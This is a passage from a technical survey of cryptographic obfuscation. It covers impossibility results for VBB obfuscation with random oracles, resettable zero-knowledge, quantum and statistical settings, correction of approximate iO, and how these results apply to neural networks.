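Canetti and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the oracle. They showed how to turn any obfuscator that uses a random oracle into one that doesn't, at the cost of some errors. The new obfuscator works as follows:

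1. It runs the original obfuscator and makes up a random answer to each oracle query. This produces an obfuscated program C that still expects an oracle.
2. It runs C on many random inputs. If C repeats a query from step 1 or from an earlier run, it gets the same answer as before. Otherwise it gets a new random answer. The obfuscator records all the queries that C makes in these test runs, with their answers.
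3. It publishes C together with this record and a supply of unused random answers. The published program runs C, answers queries from the record where possible, and uses the unused answers for the rest.

The queries from step 1 can contain secrets, so they are not published, although publishing them would be simpler and the program would then make no new errors. In the example above, the original obfuscator queries the oracle on α, so a published list would include α. The test runs use random inputs, which practically never include α.

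### Why the record is safe to publish

An attacker learns nothing new from the record, because they could have produced it themselves. Anyone who has C and can query the oracle can run C on random inputs, write down the queries and answers, and add some random strings. The result has exactly the same distribution as the program that the new obfuscator publishes.

So if an attacker can learn something from the published program, another attacker can learn it from C and the oracle. If the original obfuscator is secure, a simulator can compute the same thing using only queries to the original program, so that simulator also works for the new obfuscator.

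### How many test runs are enough

A made-up answer can cause an error only if the original obfuscator made the same query in step 1, because C may depend on the answer to that query, as the program in the example depends on R(α). For a query the obfuscator did not make, a new random answer works as well as any other.

Let ℓ be the largest number of queries that the original obfuscator makes, and let |C| be the size of C, which also limits how many queries C makes in one run. Pick one of the ℓ queries from step 1 and one position in the run, such as the fifth query. Suppose that C makes the chosen query at that position with probability p on a random input. This can cause an error only if C makes the query now but didn't make it in any of the t test runs. The probability of that is at most

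p(1 − p)ᵗ < 1/t,

whatever p is. If p is large, the test runs almost certainly include the query. If p is tiny, the query hardly ever matters.

There are at most |C| · ℓ combinations of a query and a position, so the total probability of an error is below |C| · ℓ/t. With t = |C| · ℓ/δ test runs, this probability is at most δ.

For example, if |C| = 1,000, ℓ = 100 and δ = 0.01, the obfuscator needs 1,000 × 100/0.01 = 10 million test runs. The table shows how much error a single combination can cause.

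| How often C makes the query | Chance that all test runs miss it | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 in a million inputs | 0.005% | 0.05 in a billion |
| On 1 in 10 million inputs | 37% | 37 in a billion |
| On 1 in a billion inputs | 99% | 1 in a billion |

The middle row is the worst case. Even if all 100,000 combinations were this bad, the total error would be about 0.37%, well under the permitted 1%.

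If we consider only whether C makes a query, and not at which position, the factor |C| disappears and 10,000 runs are enough. This reduction isn't necessary, since the proof only requires the number of runs to be polynomial.

### Why this needs the robust theorem

If the original obfuscator makes no errors, the new one produces programs that are right on 99% of inputs on average and don't need an oracle. Bitansky and Paneth's theorem rules out secure obfuscators of this kind, so the original can't be secure either. Like their theorem, this conclusion assumes trapdoor permutations exist.

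The theorem for exact programs would not have been enough. In the example with the secret input α, the published program queries the oracle on α when it receives α. The record doesn't contain this query, so the program uses a random answer, which almost certainly differs from R(α), and outputs 0. The program then outputs 0 on practically every input, and its secret is useless.

The theorem about per-input approximation doesn't help either, because nearly every program the new obfuscator produces is wrong on the same input α. The proof needs functions whose secret can still be recovered from a program that is wrong on any small set of inputs.

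The robust theorem covers any error noticeably below one half, so the result also applies to obfuscators that use a random oracle and already make errors. For example, if the original obfuscator is wrong on 40% of inputs, choosing δ = 0.05 gives an obfuscator without an oracle that is wrong on at most 45%. Canetti and colleagues also extended the result to random permutations that everyone can compute in both directions.

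Their proof follows the same plan as a well-known 1989 argument by Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich, who showed that a random oracle isn't enough for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Both proofs first remove the oracle and then use an impossibility result for the setting without one.

In practice, programmers replace a random oracle with a hash function whose code is public, so the ordinary impossibility theorem applies. The result about random oracles still matters because cryptographers often design obfuscators in an idealized model first. It shows that such a model needs more structure than a random function has to make obfuscation possible.

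Some models do have enough structure for general VBB obfuscation. Several groups built obfuscators using oracles for *graded encodings*, which let users add and multiply hidden numbers and test whether a result is zero. Made-up answers could not replace these oracles' answers, which have to follow the rules of arithmetic. But Rafael Pass and abhi shelat later used a similar reduction to rule out general VBB obfuscation with graded encodings that can evaluate only polynomials of constant degree. The successful constructions need a degree that grows with the size of the program.

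### Proofs that survive a reset

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can also be a conversation between a prover and a verifier. Many such proofs depend on an unpredictable challenge from the verifier. A prover who knew the challenge in advance could prepare for it and convince the verifier of a false statement, so these proofs are vulnerable if the prover can reset the verifier. Suppose the verifier is a smart card that can't generate new random numbers after losing power. A cheating prover could look at the challenge, cut the power, and start again with a first message that fits the challenge. A virtual machine that can be restored from a saved copy has the same weakness.

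A proof is *resettably sound* if no efficient prover can convince the verifier of a false statement by resetting the verifier. This property is hard to combine with zero knowledge. To show that a proof reveals nothing, cryptographers construct a simulator that produces a realistic conversation with the verifier without the prover's evidence that the statement is true. (This simulator has a different role from the one in the definition of VBB obfuscation.) Traditional simulators treat the verifier as a black box and rewind it to an earlier point when an attempt fails. A prover who can reset the verifier can do the same, and could therefore run the simulator to convince the verifier of a false statement.

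The simulator can gain the advantage it needs over the prover by using the verifier's code. This is allowed because the simulator only has to show that the verifier could have produced the conversation without help. A resetting prover has only oracle access to the verifier. Unobfuscatable functions are designed so that anyone with code that computes them can learn a secret that oracle access does not reveal.

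Bitansky and Paneth used them in a protocol with three main steps:

1. The verifier picks a function f_k from an unobfuscatable family and commits to its secret key k.
2. The prover chooses an input x and learns f_k(x) through a *secure function evaluation*, a protocol that hides x from the verifier and everything about k except f_k(x) from the prover.
3. The prover proves that either the original statement is true or the prover knows k. The proof doesn't reveal which.

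An honest prover uses the first option in step 3 and never needs k. A cheating prover can reset the verifier and learn f_k(x) for many values of x, but this only gives it oracle access to f_k, which doesn't reveal k. It therefore can't use the second option, and it can't use the first if the statement is false.

The simulator turns the verifier's code into a program for f_k, extracts k, and uses the second option. It can then complete the conversation without a proof that the original statement is true.

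### Why verifiers that stop responding cause trouble

A malicious verifier can't return a wrong value of f_k without getting caught, but it can stop responding.

If the verifier answers only 10% of the time, the simulator can build a program that contains 200 copies of the verifier with different random choices and outputs the first answer. The chance that all 200 copies fail to answer is less than one in a billion. The program is then almost always right on any input chosen in advance, but it may not compute f_k exactly.

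The remaining errors can still defeat an extractor that needs exact code. In the protocol, the prover encrypts its inputs with a key s that it chose earlier. Suppose it encrypts x as x ⊕ s. A malicious verifier could stop whenever it receives all zeros, which happens only when x = s. The verifier doesn't know s, but the simulator's program contains it. The original extractor chooses its queries based on the program's code, so it might submit s, the one input that always fails.

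For this reason, Bitansky and Paneth used the functions that Barak and colleagues had designed for per-input approximation. The extractor for those functions makes queries that are almost independent of the code.

The simulator must also be fast enough on average. If the verifier completes the evaluation with probability ε, the simulator needs a program containing about n/ε copies of the verifier, where n is the security parameter. The extractor's running time is roughly the square of the program's size, or n²/ε² if we ignore the size of each copy. The simulator runs the extractor only when the verifier completes the evaluation, so the extractor's average running time is ε × n²/ε² = n²/ε, which can be enormous if ε is tiny.

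The solution is to do the secure function evaluation twice. If the verifier completes both evaluations with probability ε, it completes at least one of them with probability √ε or more. The simulator uses that one, so its program needs only n/√ε copies, and its average running time falls to ε × n²/ε = n². If ε is one in a million, repeating the evaluation makes the simulator a million times faster on average.

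### Weaker assumptions and fewer rounds

Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Yehuda Lindell had already constructed resettably sound zero-knowledge protocols in 2001, in *Resettably-sound zero-knowledge and its applications*. They assumed that collision-free hash functions exist, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Their simulator used an earlier technique of Barak's, in which the secret it knows is the verifier's entire code. Proving a statement about such a long secret requires complex proof techniques. In the protocol based on unobfuscatable functions, the secret is a short key of fixed length.

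Bitansky and Paneth's first protocol replaced collision-free hashing with *oblivious transfer*, which lets a receiver obtain one of two messages without the sender learning which one. Neither assumption is known to imply the other.

Robust functions made it possible to weaken the assumption further. With them, the verifier may even see the prover's inputs, so an honest prover can send a random x openly. A malicious verifier can then choose which inputs to refuse. But if it answers a noticeable fraction of random inputs, its code gives a program that often refuses to answer but never answers incorrectly. The theorem about refusals covers such programs and assumes only one-way functions. Bitansky and Paneth's 2013 paper therefore needed only one-way functions for resettably sound zero knowledge, and it also reduced the number of rounds.

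The same paper gives a three-message protocol in which the prover shows that it knows a secret. The protocol stays secure even if each side can reset the other. In 2013, Kai-Min Chung, Rafael Pass and Karn Seth independently used a different method to obtain resettably sound zero knowledge from one-way functions. By 2014, Chung, Pass and colleagues had a four-round version.

### From resettable proofs back to unobfuscatable functions

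Conversely, Bitansky and Paneth showed how to turn a resettably sound zero-knowledge protocol into an unobfuscatable family. The protocol has to be an *argument of knowledge*, meaning that anyone who convinces the verifier must know why the statement is true, even if they can reset the verifier.

Let g be a one-way function. Each function in the family contains a random x, the verifier's random choices r, and a secret bit b. It accepts three types of query:

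- On a special input, it returns y = g(x).
- Given the prover's messages so far, it returns the verifier's next message in a proof that y has a preimage under g.
- Given all the prover's messages, it returns b if the verifier would accept the proof, and an error symbol otherwise.

Someone with oracle access is in the position of a resetting prover. To learn b, they have to convince the verifier. This requires knowing a preimage of y, so they would have inverted g.

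Someone with the function's code also has the verifier's code. They can run the zero-knowledge simulator on the verifier's code to produce a conversation that the verifier accepts, then submit the prover's messages to get b. This uses the simulator as an extractor, although it was designed to show that the proof reveals nothing.

These functions are unobfuscatable but not robust. The bit b appears only when the verifier accepts, which must be extremely rare on random inputs, because otherwise random queries would reveal b. An obfuscator could therefore remove b and still produce a program that is correct on almost every input.

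### Quantum programs

The results so far concern obfuscators that output ordinary programs. An obfuscator could instead output a quantum state, which the user would run on a quantum computer using a fixed public procedure. This seems promising because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one usually disturbs it. An attacker might therefore be unable to inspect the program or use it more than once.

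*Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020) proves that virtual black-box obfuscation can't work for every ordinary circuit, even if the obfuscator turns circuits into quantum states. The proof assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve *learning with errors*, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time.

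Their attack resembles the one on ordinary programs. The circuit either maps α to β or always outputs zeros, and it also gives out an encryption of α. The attacker uses quantum homomorphic encryption to run the obfuscated state on the encrypted α and checks whether the result is an encryption of β.

The attacker needs to use the state several times, because it must first obtain the encrypted α and the keys. It can reuse the state because the circuit has a definite output for each input, and copying a definite output doesn't disturb the state. After copying the output, the attacker can run the computation backwards to recover the original state. If the output is within a distance ε of the correct one, the recovery changes the state by at most 2√ε, which is 0.002 when ε is one in a million.

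Running the state on encrypted data is riskier, because the result may be a mixture of many different encryptions of β, and measuring it could damage the state. Alagic and colleagues therefore made this the last step. The attacker can't use the state afterwards to check the result, so the circuit provides a separate program in advance that recognizes encryptions of β. This program contains the decryption key, which the impossibility proof hides using ordinary VBB obfuscation. Under a suitable version of the same assumption, such obfuscation is possible for programs that compare the result of a computation with a random secret value.

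Size is also a problem, similar to the one that prevents a circuit from taking its own code as input. Deeper computations need a longer public key, but storing a longer key would make the circuit larger, which could make the obfuscated computation deeper still. The circuit therefore generates the key in small blocks on request.

Bitansky, Kellner and Shmueli (2021), in *Post-quantum Resettably-Sound Zero Knowledge*, reached the same conclusion through resettable proofs. They constructed a protocol that remains sound even if the prover has a quantum computer and can query the verifier on many messages in superposition. The construction assumes that learning with errors is hard for quantum computers and that quantum homomorphic encryption exists. They then showed that any such protocol, together with one-way functions that resist quantum attacks, rules out general quantum VBB obfuscation.

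This second proof is more complicated and uses similar assumptions. But if someone constructs a suitable protocol from weaker assumptions, the impossibility result will need only those assumptions and the one-way functions. The impossibility of efficient VBB obfuscation for ordinary programs, by contrast, needs no assumptions.

### How much error the quantum results allow

The standard definition of quantum obfuscation allows a negligible error on each input because quantum computations are probabilistic. Alagic and colleagues also allow larger errors, and they give an explicit bound for a simpler version of their theorem, in which the attacker receives the encrypted α, the public key and the checking program separately and uses the quantum state only once.

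Let ε_f be the largest error on any input, and let ε_s be how far the simulator's probability of outputting 1 may differ from the attacker's. The attacker outputs 1 with probability at least 1 − ε_f if the circuit maps α to β, and at most ε_f if it always outputs zeros. The simulator's two probabilities must therefore differ by at least 1 − 2ε_f − 2ε_s. For example, if ε_f is 20% and ε_s is 10%, they must differ by at least 40 percentage points. But a simulator with only oracle access outputs 1 with nearly the same probability for both circuits, so obfuscation is impossible whenever ε_f + ε_s is noticeably below one half.

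The proof by Bitansky and colleagues starts with a quantum program that computes the function perfectly, though they note that an almost perfect one is enough. The program must be reusable, because the simulator runs it to compute each of the verifier's messages in turn.

Both proofs require the obfuscated program to be reliable on every input, so neither rules out average-case quantum obfuscation. The two circuits in Alagic and colleagues' attack differ only at α, so an obfuscator that may be wrong on a few inputs could replace one with the other. In the construction based on resettable proofs, such an obfuscator could remove the secret, because it appears only when the verifier accepts. A proof that rules out average-case obfuscation would need functions whose secret an attacker can extract from a quantum state even when the obfuscator chooses the inputs on which the state gives wrong outputs.

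## Does approximate correctness help when the security goal is weaker?

Since VBB obfuscation is impossible in general, cryptographers turned to weaker security goals. The most important of these, *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO), may well be achievable for all programs. Allowing errors does little to make iO easier to achieve, because under fairly standard assumptions, an iO obfuscator whose programs are correct on 51% of inputs can be used to build one whose programs are correct on all inputs.

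### What indistinguishability obfuscation hides

Barak and colleagues proposed iO in the same paper that ruled out general VBB obfuscation. The conditions on functionality and size stay the same, but security now only compares programs with each other. If C₀ and C₁ are equally large circuits that compute the same function, then for every efficient attacker A,

| Pr[A(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] | ≤ ε,

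where ε is negligible.

For example, suppose a program checks whether a number is even, but also contains a line that prints the word "tulip" if the number is both even and odd. A second program is identical except that the word is "zebra". That line never runs, so the two programs compute the same function, and they are equally long. Someone who receives an iO obfuscation of one of them can't tell which word the original contained.

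iO doesn't protect facts that every version of a program gives away, which is why the unobfuscatable families don't rule it out. Their secret γ is part of the function, since the program outputs it on input α. Two programs with different values of γ compute different functions, so their obfuscations may look different. Two programs that compute the same function have the same γ, so an extractor gets the same answer from both and can't use it to tell them apart.

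Goldwasser and Rothblum proved in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that an efficient iO obfuscator hides as much as any equivalent program of the same size could. Suppose an attacker can learn some fact from O(C), and C′ is an equivalent program of the same size as C that is supposed to hide it. The attacker can obfuscate C′ and get a program that is indistinguishable from O(C), so the attacker can learn the fact from C′ too.

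An obfuscator with unlimited time can achieve iO by going through all circuits in a fixed order and publishing the first one that computes the same function as the original. Equivalent circuits then give the same published circuit. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues point out in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* that this search would be efficient if P = NP. So a proof that efficient iO is impossible would also prove P ≠ NP.

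### Errors that voting can remove

Komargodski and colleagues distinguish an *imperfect* obfuscator, which has a negligible chance of producing a program that is wrong on even one input, from per-input approximation, which allows every obfuscated program to be wrong on some inputs. They observe that the two are equivalent under iO, because repetition turns per-input approximation into imperfect obfuscation.

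A majority vote can remove even a fixed error, such as 1% per input. Suppose inputs are 128 bits long, and a new obfuscator packages 73 independent obfuscations of the same circuit and takes their majority vote. The vote fails on a given input with probability below 1/2¹⁶⁹. Since there are 2¹²⁸ inputs, the chance that it fails on at least one of them is below one in a trillion.

The package is still secure. To see why, we can replace the 73 obfuscations of C₀ with obfuscations of C₁, one at a time. If an attacker noticed one of these replacements, someone who knew both circuits could produce the other 72 obfuscations and use the attacker to break iO for a single obfuscation. This argument doesn't work for VBB obfuscation, because a simulator has only oracle access and can't produce the other copies.

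### Hiding the input from the program

Voting among obfuscated programs doesn't help if they are all wrong on the same inputs. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan (2015) solve this problem for an iO obfuscator whose programs agree with the original on a fraction ½ + ε of inputs from a certain distribution that is easy to sample. They turn it into an obfuscator whose programs agree with the original on all inputs.

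Their method relies on *secure computation*, which lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Here the user is one party and the obfuscated program is the other. With a two-message protocol, the idea is roughly as follows:

1. Instead of C, the obfuscator obfuscates a circuit C* that takes an encrypted input and returns an encryption of C's output.
2. A user who wants C(x) encrypts x with a fresh key, runs the obfuscated C* on the ciphertext, and decrypts the reply.
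3. The user repeats this with many independent obfuscations of C* and takes the majority answer.

If the obfuscated C* is right on 60% of encryptions of zeros, it must be right on almost exactly 60% of encryptions of any other input. If it were right on only 50% of encryptions of α, for example, anyone could break the encryption by checking how often its replies match those of the original C*, since the match rate would distinguish encryptions of α from encryptions of zeros. So it's enough to require agreement on encryptions of zeros, whatever inputs users care about.

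The encryption thus does for every circuit what random self-reducibility does for parity functions. The obfuscator can't recognise encryptions of α because the user chooses the key, whereas the unobfuscatable functions had the key built in.

If each attempt is right 60% of the time, a vote over 6,000 obfuscations is enough for 128-bit inputs. The chance that the vote fails on even one input is again below one in a trillion. The new obfuscator can also choose the encryption keys itself, independently of the old obfuscator's coin tosses, and build them into the final program. The result is an ordinary circuit that takes x and returns C(x).

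### The price of removing the errors

Proving that the new obfuscator is secure takes more work because two equivalent circuits C₀ and C₁ may process an encrypted input differently. C₀* and C₁* can then return different encryptions of the same answer, so they compute different functions and iO doesn't apply to them directly. The protocol has to ensure that the replies reveal nothing about the circuit except its output. The proof can then switch from C₀* to C₁* one possible ciphertext at a time.

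With 1,000-bit ciphertexts, this takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Even a negligible risk at each step could add up to a large one, so the transformation assumes *subexponential security*, which means that an attacker's advantage is at most 1/2^(k^c) for some constant c > 0, where k is the security parameter. If c is ½, setting k to four million limits the risk at each step to 1/2²⁰⁰⁰ and the total risk to 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰.

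The secure computation protocol also requires an assumption, but any of several standard ones will do, such as the hardness of learning with errors. Ensuring that the obfuscator never produces a faulty program, even with negligible probability, requires a further assumption about replacing random choices with deterministic ones (derandomization). Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Compressing Obfuscation*, describe this combination of subexponential security and derandomization as the only known way to get from approximate to perfect iO.

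In a weaker form of iO, the obfuscated program only has to be somewhat smaller than a full table of its outputs. An obfuscator of this kind that is correct with probability noticeably above one half, over random inputs and its own randomness, can be made perfectly correct without subexponential security. The proof assumes that learning with errors is hard and that non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs exist. This weaker form is useful because, together with learning with errors, it yields full iO if both are subexponentially secure.

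Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan also use their transformation to repair obfuscators designed with idealized tools such as random oracles. Removing the oracle introduces errors, as in the proof by Canetti and colleagues, and the transformation corrects them.

### Attackers with unlimited time

Allowing errors might still help with *statistical* iO, where even an attacker with unlimited computing time can't distinguish the obfuscations of equivalent circuits. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that efficient statistical iO that makes no errors would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, and most researchers believe each class is larger than the one before it.

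*The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator* (Volkovich, 2021) gives a short proof that a perfect obfuscator would imply NP = coNP. To prove that a logical formula has no solution, someone can present two strings of coin tosses, one for obfuscating the formula and one for obfuscating a circuit that always outputs 0, that produce the same obfuscated program. If the formula has no solution, such strings exist, because the two sets of possible programs must overlap. If it has a solution, they can't exist, because a perfect obfuscator never produces the same program from two different functions. Every unsolvable formula would then have a short, easily checked proof, which would mean that NP = coNP.

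Volkovich also covers imperfect obfuscators. If the obfuscated program is correct on every input with probability 1 − ε, an attacker with unlimited computing power can distinguish obfuscations of two different functions with an advantage of at least 1 − 2ε by checking which function the program computes. No imperfect statistical obfuscator exists for any ε noticeably below one half unless NP is contained in coAM, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. This result doesn't assume that one-way functions exist.

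Average-case errors are harder to rule out, because a program that always outputs 0 approximates any formula with a single solution. Brakerski and colleagues therefore hid the formula inside a pseudorandom function F with one-bit outputs. For a formula Ψ and a random string s, they define

X(x) = F(x) ⊕ Ψ(x ⊕ s).

If Ψ has no solution, X is the same function as F. If Ψ has exactly one solution, X differs from F at a single random input x₀.

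The obfuscated program must usually preserve that difference. Another circuit for X stores the value at x₀ separately and uses a restricted key for F that works on every other input. Someone with this circuit can't tell whether the stored bit is F(x₀) or its opposite. If the bit is F(x₀), the circuit is equivalent to an ordinary circuit for F, in which x₀ is just another random input, so the obfuscated program is correct at x₀ with probability about 1 − ε. It must be correct about as often when the bit is flipped, because otherwise an attacker could use the obfuscator to tell the two cases apart and break F.

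An obfuscation of X therefore gives the flipped bit at x₀ with probability about 1 − ε, while an obfuscation of F gives it with probability at most about ε. If ε is 10%, an unlimited attacker who knows x₀ can tell the two obfuscations apart with an advantage of about 80 percentage points. This gap would allow short interactive proofs both that a formula has a solution and that a formula has none.

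Brakerski and colleagues conclude that if one-way functions exist and NP is not contained in AM ∩ coAM, statistical iO is impossible, even if the obfuscated program only has to agree with the original slightly more than half the time. This rules out one way of building public-key encryption, because one-way functions and approximate statistical iO would together have been enough. If one-way functions don't exist, a form of approximate statistical iO that works for average-case programs does exist, but most cryptography would then be impossible.

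The impossibility proof also covers a weaker security goal, where obfuscations of equivalent circuits only have to be similar, so an unlimited attacker may have some advantage δ in telling them apart. It rules out any δ noticeably below (1 − 2ε)/3, where ε is the allowed probability of a wrong output. A trivial method achieves δ = 1 − 2ε by publishing the original circuit with probability δ and otherwise publishing a program that always outputs the same random bit.

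| Average error ε | Advantages ruled out | Advantage with the trivial method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below 33% | 100% |
| 10% | Below 27% | 80% |
| 25% | Below 17% | 50% |
| 40% | Below 7% | 20% |

A small part of the gap between the last two columns would still be enough to build public-key encryption from one-way functions.

Approximation helps with very simple programs. Asharov and colleagues constructed statistically secure obfuscators for constant-depth circuits. These obfuscators compress a circuit's table of outputs much more if errors are allowed. The approximate version uses an algorithm that learns such circuits from examples. Since the learned program depends only on the function the circuit computes, equivalent circuits lead to the same distribution of programs. But this method can't protect a pseudorandom function, because no efficient algorithm can learn one from examples.

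### Imperfect obfuscation still gives one-way functions

Komargodski and colleagues showed that iO still provides one-way functions when there is a negligible probability that the obfuscated program is wrong on even one input. They assume that efficient randomized algorithms can't solve all problems in NP, even if the algorithms only have to work for infinitely many input lengths.

The proof is simple for a perfect obfuscator. Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, and let f(r) be the obfuscation of Z with coin tosses r. Someone who could invert f could test whether a formula has a solution by obfuscating the formula and trying to find an r for which f(r) is the same program. If the formula has no solution, its obfuscation looks like an obfuscation of Z, so the inverter usually succeeds. If it has a solution, no such r exists. An efficient inverter would therefore solve an NP-complete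 problem.

An imperfect obfuscator might occasionally turn a formula with a solution into a program that always outputs 0, so an r could exist by accident. Komargodski and colleagues therefore estimate how many strings of coin tosses lead to the same program. For a typical obfuscation of Z, far fewer strings can produce the same program from a circuit with a solution, because otherwise the obfuscator would make too many errors. To make one inverter work for every formula, they obfuscate Z twice. They then estimate how many strings would turn the obfuscated formula into that doubly obfuscated Z, and compare this with the number for a once-obfuscated Z.

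They also proved that efficient VBB obfuscation of point functions implies one-way functions, even if the obfuscation is imperfect. The proof extends the argument that Barak and colleagues used for perfect obfuscators and needs no other assumption.

### Programs that VBB obfuscation can protect

Restricting which programs must be obfuscated helps achieve VBB security more than allowing errors does. For point functions, for example, Goldwasser and Rothblum list constructions based on a random oracle, on a strong version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, and on one-way permutations that are exceptionally hard to invert.

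The random-oracle construction is wrong only if another input has the same oracle value as the secret input α. With 128-bit inputs and 384-bit oracle values, the probability that any such input exists is below 1/2²⁵⁶. Wee's construction has a similarly tiny chance of a collision.

Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, obfuscate a much larger class of programs. A *compute-and-compare program* applies a function f to its input and outputs 1 if the result equals a secret target y, and 0 otherwise. For example, f might return the bits at 128 secret positions of a longer string, and y might be the values those bits must have. The obfuscated program hides both f and y if learning with errors is hard and y is sufficiently unpredictable to someone who knows f. Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently found essentially the same construction in *Lockable Obfuscation*.

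Program D from the original impossibility proof is also a compute-and-compare program, since it runs its input on α and compares the result with β. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the attacker in that proof also has code for C, which maps α to β. Anyone who knows D's function, and therefore α, can then predict the target β with certainty, so the security guarantee no longer applies.

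The compute-and-compare constructions use noisy arithmetic, so with negligible probability over the obfuscator's coins, an obfuscated program could accept an input that it should reject. These errors are a side effect and don't explain why the constructions are secure. Wichs and Zirdelis note that correctness matters precisely for users who know enough about y to find an accepted input, so a program that always outputs 0 could not replace the obfuscated program.

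### Where constructions of iO stand

In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO for all circuits from four established assumptions, each with subexponential hardness. The assumptions concern two kinds of noisy linear equations, very simple pseudorandom generators, and pairings on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break the assumption about pairings.

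In late 2025, the main open question was still whether iO can resist quantum computers, according to *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025). The lattice-based candidates it describes all rely on new assumptions, many of which have since been broken. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) proposed another such assumption after attacks weakened earlier ones.

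Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) weakened the assumptions needed for some applications in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*. They obfuscate Turing machines without assuming subexponentially secure iO, provided that a particular formal theory can prove the machines equivalent.

Obfuscation still takes far too much computation for ordinary software. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of an Ethereum Foundation research team, lists obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits as a goal for 2026. A 64-bit input is too short to hold one of the 128-bit secrets in the earlier examples.

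Tolerating errors could still make general iO easier to design. A cryptographer could aim for 51% agreement and then remove the errors, which would give exact iO if the construction had subexponential security and the transformation's assumptions held. General VBB obfuscation, by contrast, remains impossible even at 51% agreement.

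## Does the impossibility apply to neural networks that are only approximately preserved?

No method can obfuscate every neural network as a virtual black box, even if the obfuscated network only has to match the original on 51% of random inputs. But people judge networks on photographs, text and other natural data. An obfuscator whose output only has to match the original on natural data might avoid the theorem by removing the parts of the network that such data rarely activates.

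### Networks are circuits, and circuits are networks

A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called *weights*, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so logic gates can do every step. A network on a real computer is therefore a circuit with the weights built in.

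Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a few hundred gates, so a circuit for a network with a billion 8-bit weights needs hundreds of billions of gates. But the number of gates grows only in proportion to the number of multiplications, and the theorems cover circuits of any polynomial size.

Neurons can also act as logic gates. For bits a and b, 1 − a computes NOT a, and ReLU(a + b − 1) computes a AND b, because a + b − 1 is positive only when both bits are 1. These two gates are enough to build any circuit, including the unobfuscatable ones.

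One complication is that a network also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. Someone with oracle access could submit 0.5 and get outputs that the original circuit never gives, which might reveal the secret. A first layer that rounds each input prevents this. If inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, like the brightness of a pixel, then

ReLU(x − 127) − ReLU(x − 128)

is 0 for x up to 127 and 1 from 128 upwards. Queries to the network then reveal exactly what queries to the circuit would. Half of the 256 values become 0 and half become 1, so random pixels turn into random bits.

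An obfuscator for all networks would thus give an obfuscator for all circuits, which the exact theorem rules out. If trapdoor permutations exist, Bitansky and Paneth's theorem also rules out approximate obfuscators whose obfuscated circuits agree with the originals on noticeably more than half of inputs.

The impossibility still holds if the obfuscated network may make a small numerical error on every input, instead of giving wrong answers on some. This kind of error matters because many networks output numbers such as probabilities. Suppose the unobfuscatable part outputs 0s and 1s, and the obfuscated network is never off by more than 0.1. Rounding its outputs gives the exact answers, so the original extractor works.

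A useful network can also be unobfuscatable. Barak and colleagues showed how to attach an unobfuscatable function to a working signature scheme. Each output contains a signature, the function's value on the same message, and the signing key masked with the function's secret. Someone who can only query the scheme learns nothing about the key, but anyone with code that computes these outputs can recover it.

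The same method should work for an image classifier. Its designer could make it also output the value of a robust unobfuscatable function, along with the classifier's own weights encrypted under that function's secret. It would still classify images just as accurately. Anyone with code that still computed the extra function on enough inputs could decrypt the weights, but someone who could only query the classifier would learn no more about the weights than they could from the labels.

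### Shallow networks

The exact theorem still applies when the obfuscator is restricted to shallow networks. These correspond to the circuit class *TC0*, whose circuits have polynomial size, a number of layers that stays fixed as they grow, and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, similar to a neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a cutoff.

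A single neuron can test whether an input equals the secret α. For α = 101, it computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and checks whether the result is at least 2, which happens only for 101. So program C from the original counterexample needs very few layers. Program D is harder because it has to decrypt bits, apply a gate and encrypt the result, which requires a pseudorandom function. Barak and colleagues used one that Moni Naor and Omer Reingold had designed for constant-depth threshold circuits (TC0). D evaluates it only a fixed number of times in sequence, so the whole counterexample stays in TC0.

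The security of that function depends on an assumption, such as that factoring *Blum integers* is hard or the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in public-key cryptography. Blum integers are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 7 × 11 = 77.

Nobody appears to have placed the robust families in TC0. Canetti and colleagues restate the robust theorem for function families in general, without naming any class of shallow circuits. Shallow circuits may not be enough, because each output of Bitansky and Paneth's function includes a proof that the answer is correct, and writing that proof takes much more computation than computing the answer. So an obfuscator that is allowed to make errors on some inputs might still be able to handle all networks with a small fixed number of layers.

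This gap matters less for networks that can have as many layers as their task requires. It also matters less for a language model that takes its own output as input, because it performs more sequential steps as it generates more text.

### Photographs are not random bits

The robust theorem measures agreement on uniformly random inputs, whereas networks are usually tested on data like their training data. For instance, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) defines a model's error as its average error on inputs from the training distribution. A customer who buys an image classifier typically checks it on photographs set aside for testing.

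These two measures are almost unrelated. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, with 256 levels, takes up 6,272 bits. Choosing those bits at random gives something like television static. A program can agree with a network on 99% of random bit strings and be wrong on every photograph, or be right on every photograph and output nonsense on everything else.

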